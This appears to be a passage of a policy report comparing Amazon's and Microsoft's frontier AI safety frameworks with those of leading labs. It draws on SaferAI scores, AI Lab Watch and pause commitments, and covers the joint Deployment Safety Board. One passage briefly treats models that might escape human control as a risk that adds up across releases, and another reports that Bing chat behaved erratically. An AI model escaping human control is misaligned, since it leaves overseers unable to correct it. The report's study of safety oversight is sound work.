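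As with Amazon and Claude, one argument for leaving the testing to the developer is that a second full evaluation would repeat much of the work. But the developer also profits from the model's release. A distributor with its own standard could catch a mistake or resist a rushed launch, and Microsoft once had a formal arrangement for doing so.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, as Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) explains. The companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in products. Their teams gave the board detailed records of the risks they had found, how they had tested for them and how they had responded. The board also considered a model's new abilities.

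By October 2023, the joint Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. After the board's review, Microsoft separately reviewed the safety of the model as part of a finished product. The company advised the British government to read its answers together with OpenAI's for a full account of how the two managed these models. Microsoft's later Frontier Governance Framework does not similarly explain how the companies divide responsibility.

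In the board's best-known lapse, Microsoft tested GPT-4 through its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without telling users or getting the board's clearance, according to an investigation the New Yorker published in April 2026. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* notes that the journalists, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

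Windows Central's earlier article *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* supports part of this account. It described evidence that Microsoft was publicly testing the chatbot in November 2022 and that the chatbot already behaved erratically. The claim about the board depends on the New Yorker's investigation. Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 doesn't contradict that claim, because the review could have happened after the Indian test began. If the account is right, one partner could expose the public to a model before their joint review had approved it.

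It's unclear whether the joint board still exists. Neither version of the framework mentions it. In the 2026 transparency report, Microsoft lists the Responsible AI Council and a committee of its board of directors as part of its AI oversight structure, but not the joint board. Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced that the joint board closed. It may have continued privately, or the companies may have let it lapse as their partnership loosened.

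### A less exclusive partnership

The companies revised their agreement again in 2026. In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that Microsoft had given up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products.

OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter ending September 30, 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026), citing Microsoft's quarterly filing, reports that this was more than the company earned from Xbox or from search and advertising. OpenAI plans to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, according to *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026).

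Microsoft therefore has a strong reason to keep selling OpenAI's models. It also has less power to keep a dangerous one off the market, because customers may be able to get it elsewhere. Microsoft could still keep such a model out of Azure and its own products, but neither version of its framework sets a threshold for doing so.

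## How outside reviewers compared the two with the three leading labs

Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks drew little outside comment when they came out in February 2025. That month, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the first sixteen companies to sign the Seoul pledge. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project found risk thresholds vague at every company, "including OpenAI and Microsoft". Its announcement did not mention Amazon's policy and made no other criticism of Microsoft's.

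In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and revised the study in March 2026.

### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI took its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't address, 50% if it covers the subject with important gaps, and 100% if it covers the subject in an exemplary way. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

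The criteria fall into four groups:

- Risk identification: how the company finds dangers, including unfamiliar ones, and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company accepts, and which measurements would show that a model exceeds it.
- Risk treatment: security, safeguards and continued monitoring.
- Risk governance: who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks that staff follow the rules.

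Some criteria count more than others within a group, but each group makes up a quarter of the overall score.

| Group | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Amazon | Median of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 26% | 32% | 22% | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Analysis | 21% | 28% | 21% | 13% | 16% | 17% |
| Treatment | 41% | 38% | 27% | 28% | 23% | 21% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 11% | 24% | 22% | 20% |
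| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

Microsoft's overall score is the average of its four group scores:

(7 + 13 + 28 + 24) ÷ 4 = 72 ÷ 4 = 18

Amazon's group scores also add up to 72, and Google DeepMind's add up to 81, so the three companies are close together and well behind Anthropic and OpenAI. G42, an Emirati AI company, came third with 24%, and Meta came fourth with 21%.

These scores look low next to METR's count of common elements because SaferAI scored how fully and firmly a company spelled out each point, not just whether the point was present.

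### Where the points came from

Both companies got their worst scores for identifying risks, and Microsoft's 7% tied for the lowest of the twelve companies. Most companies monitor a few familiar dangers without explaining why they leave out others. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. No company scored above 10% for looking for unknown risks, though Amazon suggested that red teaming might reveal some.

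Other companies have given more detail. Meta describes specific attacks a model might enable and the abilities each would require. xAI sets out five steps by which someone might use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon. Google DeepMind gained points for covering harmful manipulation as well as CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

Scores for risk analysis were low across the industry. No company stated the kind of limit SaferAI wanted, such as "less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage". OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

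This group also includes a criterion on promises to stop work on a model that the company can't make safe. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each scored 50% on it. The other eight companies, including Microsoft, each scored 25% or less, even though Microsoft had promised to pause both development and deployment.

Amazon scored highest of the twelve companies for security measures, at 74%. Microsoft scored 49%, while Anthropic and OpenAI scored 40% each. Amazon names the encryption standards it uses and verifies some of its controls with formal methods, which check mathematically that a system behaves as specified. But companies earn a high score by describing their existing protection well, not by providing stronger protection for a dangerous model.

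Microsoft did especially well on a few governance criteria. It had the top score for describing how its framework fits into the rest of the company (90%) and for internal audit (50%). It scored 75% both for naming executives responsible for the risks and for letting employees report concerns anonymously with protection from retaliation. Amazon scored 75% for sharing information with governments and other companies, but 0% for internal audit. Both companies scored 75% for their rules on release decisions, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI.

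These results give some support to the companies' case for building on existing programs. But Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher on governance overall, partly because they have set up bodies specifically for AI risk. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and a trust outside its board that receives safety reports. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee can review management's decisions. Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks describe no close equivalent.

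SaferAI lowered Google DeepMind's governance score because version 3.0 of its framework no longer names the three internal councils that could review safety decisions, and refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The councils may still be doing the same work, so the low score doesn't show that Amazon and Microsoft govern their models better than Google DeepMind does.

### How much weight the scores can bear

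Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored what companies wrote, not what they did. Microsoft scored 75% for its promises to disclose risks publicly, compared with Amazon's 50%. But Amazon has published detailed tests of two Nova models, while Microsoft published no risk rating for MAI-Thinking-1, which may have been outside the scope of Microsoft's framework. Amazon also says in its answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire that it tests Nova models against its thresholds before release. Those answers were not a reply to SaferAI, and the scoring gave no points for such testing.

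The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, and a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company has dealt with 18% of the danger. A company that adopted the best-scoring provision among the twelve frameworks for each criterion would score only 51% (the study's abstract gives 54%). Amazon and Microsoft score about a third of that, and Anthropic scores two thirds. This combined total is a fairer standard than 100% because it is based on promises that AI companies have already made.

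Small differences between the companies' scores mean little because the study reports some governance scores inconsistently. Its tables give Microsoft 24% and OpenAI 35%, but its discussion gives them 27% and 39%. With the higher figures, Microsoft's overall score would rise to about 19%, and OpenAI's would match Anthropic's at 34%. Microsoft, Amazon and Google DeepMind are therefore too close to rank reliably, but Microsoft and Amazon trail OpenAI and Anthropic by about 15 points with either set of figures.

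SaferAI discloses in the study that it also helped write G42's framework, which then finished third in SaferAI's ranking. This gives SaferAI no obvious reason to favor any of the five companies compared here, but it suggests that a company can gain points by writing with the study's criteria in mind.

The scores also apply to documents that have since changed. SaferAI credited Microsoft with a promise to review its framework every six months. Microsoft relaxed this to every twelve months in February 2026, so the study must have scored the 2025 text. The newer version would probably lose points for its looser schedule and gain some for adding loss of control and harmful manipulation. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, and version 3.0 is substantially different. SaferAI also keeps ratings online and updated them in July 2026, so its current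 scores may differ.

### Reviews that looked beyond the frameworks

AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, rates companies on what they do about extreme risks as well as what they promise. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17% and Microsoft 3%, but didn't score Amazon.

The scorecard has seven weighted categories, and nearly three quarters of Microsoft's score came from one of them, help for safety research:

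15% × 0.14 = 2.1 points out of about 2.9

AI Lab Watch gave Microsoft 1% for risk assessment and 0% for preventing misuse, sharing information about risks and preparing for extreme security threats. SaferAI had given it 49% for security measures and 64% for its promises to share test results. The two reviews measured different things, and AI Lab Watch graded security so strictly that even Anthropic got only 3%. But the contrast suggests that Microsoft's written policy was much stronger than its visible work on severe risks.

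The 3% fairly describes what outsiders could see in July 2025, but it's weak evidence of how Microsoft would treat a more capable model. Microsoft still relied on OpenAI for its strongest models then, and it didn't release MAI-Thinking-1 until the following year. A company without a frontier model of its own has fewer dangerous abilities to test and less to publish.

Amazon and Microsoft did much better in a review with a wider scope. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined eight commitments that sixteen AI companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Apple scored lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%. Amazon and Microsoft each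 scored at least 60% and were in the top six.

The promises included testing for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, but also watermarking, privacy, child safety and AI education. Large responsible-AI programs cover many of these subjects, which may help explain why the two companies compared better here. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over half.

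Wang and colleagues used evidence only up to December 31, 2024, before either framework came out, so their results can't show whether the frameworks changed anything.

### Measuring risk against competitors

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, GovAI researchers Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six companies' frameworks allowed for comparisons with rival models: those of Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The researchers accept that it often makes sense to measure how much a model adds to existing risk, but they object to using competitors' models as the baseline.

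To make the comparison properly, a company must know how capable the rival model is and how well its developer protects it. Public benchmark results may be exaggerated or hard to compare, and companies keep some safeguards secret. Companies can find it difficult to judge even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had established whether the model needed them.

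Even if a company correctly judges that an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere, its own model could still add to the danger. Attackers may not know about the other model, or may find it harder to use. They may also combine the two, using each for the steps it does best. Ease of use is especially relevant to Microsoft, which counts open-weight models among the tools already available. Someone who couldn't set up a large open-weight model might still be able to use one that Microsoft runs as an online service.

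The reasoning is weaker still for models that might escape human control, because each new model is another chance for something to go wrong. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one does is nearly twice as high:

1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

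Four months earlier, the Frontier Model Forum had raised the opposing concern that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. It also warned of risk creep, so the two sides agree on much of the problem. They differ mainly on how much weight to give competition while the industry has no common rule.

OpenAI's policy is more careful than Amazon's or Microsoft's about changing safeguards in response to a rival's model. OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards stronger than that rival's and to share information that supports its decision. The clauses that Williams and colleagues quote from Amazon and Microsoft contain no such conditions, and no explanation of how either company would establish what a competitor's model can do.

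### Weaker promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is one of the most recent broad comparisons of AI companies, but it leaves out both Amazon and Microsoft. The institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale technological risks, mainly selects companies that have released the most capable models, or that once did and are still investing in new ones. It also wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. For the July 2026 edition, it used a public leaderboard from April 11. Microsoft announced MAI-Thinking-1 in June and Amazon released Ergo in December, so neither model could have counted. The institute doesn't discuss either company by name, but its selection rule suggests that it left them out because of their models' capabilities rather than a judgment about their safety.

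Seven outside experts graded the nine companies the institute did select. Anthropic got a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence for the framework grades, but the experts did the grading themselves and put the three labs in the same order as SaferAI had.

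The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the labs Amazon and Microsoft are usually compared with, had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger limit. One reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic made the clearest break when it dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0 of its policy. It argued that some promises make sense only if other companies match them, since a careful company that stops alone may fall behind. GovAI's researchers had a rather negative first reaction, but noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any of its existing safeguards. Anthropic also promised to match competitors' more effective safeguards if it could adopt them at similar cost.

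Anthropic and OpenAI now say they support having the option to pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause too. But according to the Future of Life Institute, they would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None of the proposals defines what would start a pause or who would decide when to end it.

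Microsoft compares better as a result. The 2026 version of its framework still includes a promise to pause, regardless of what competitors do. On paper, that promise is now firmer than Anthropic's, although SaferAI had scored Anthropic higher on this subject a few months earlier. Amazon's standing hasn't improved in the same way, because it never promised to stop development, only to withhold a release.

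But a promise to pause is easier to make when a company's models are well behind the frontier. Stelling and colleagues raise this possibility about frameworks in general. On 24 of their 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers got the top score, perhaps because such companies face less pressure to carry out what they write. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, a month after the institute criticized its weaker pledge. Microsoft doesn't appear to have faced a comparable decision about its own models.
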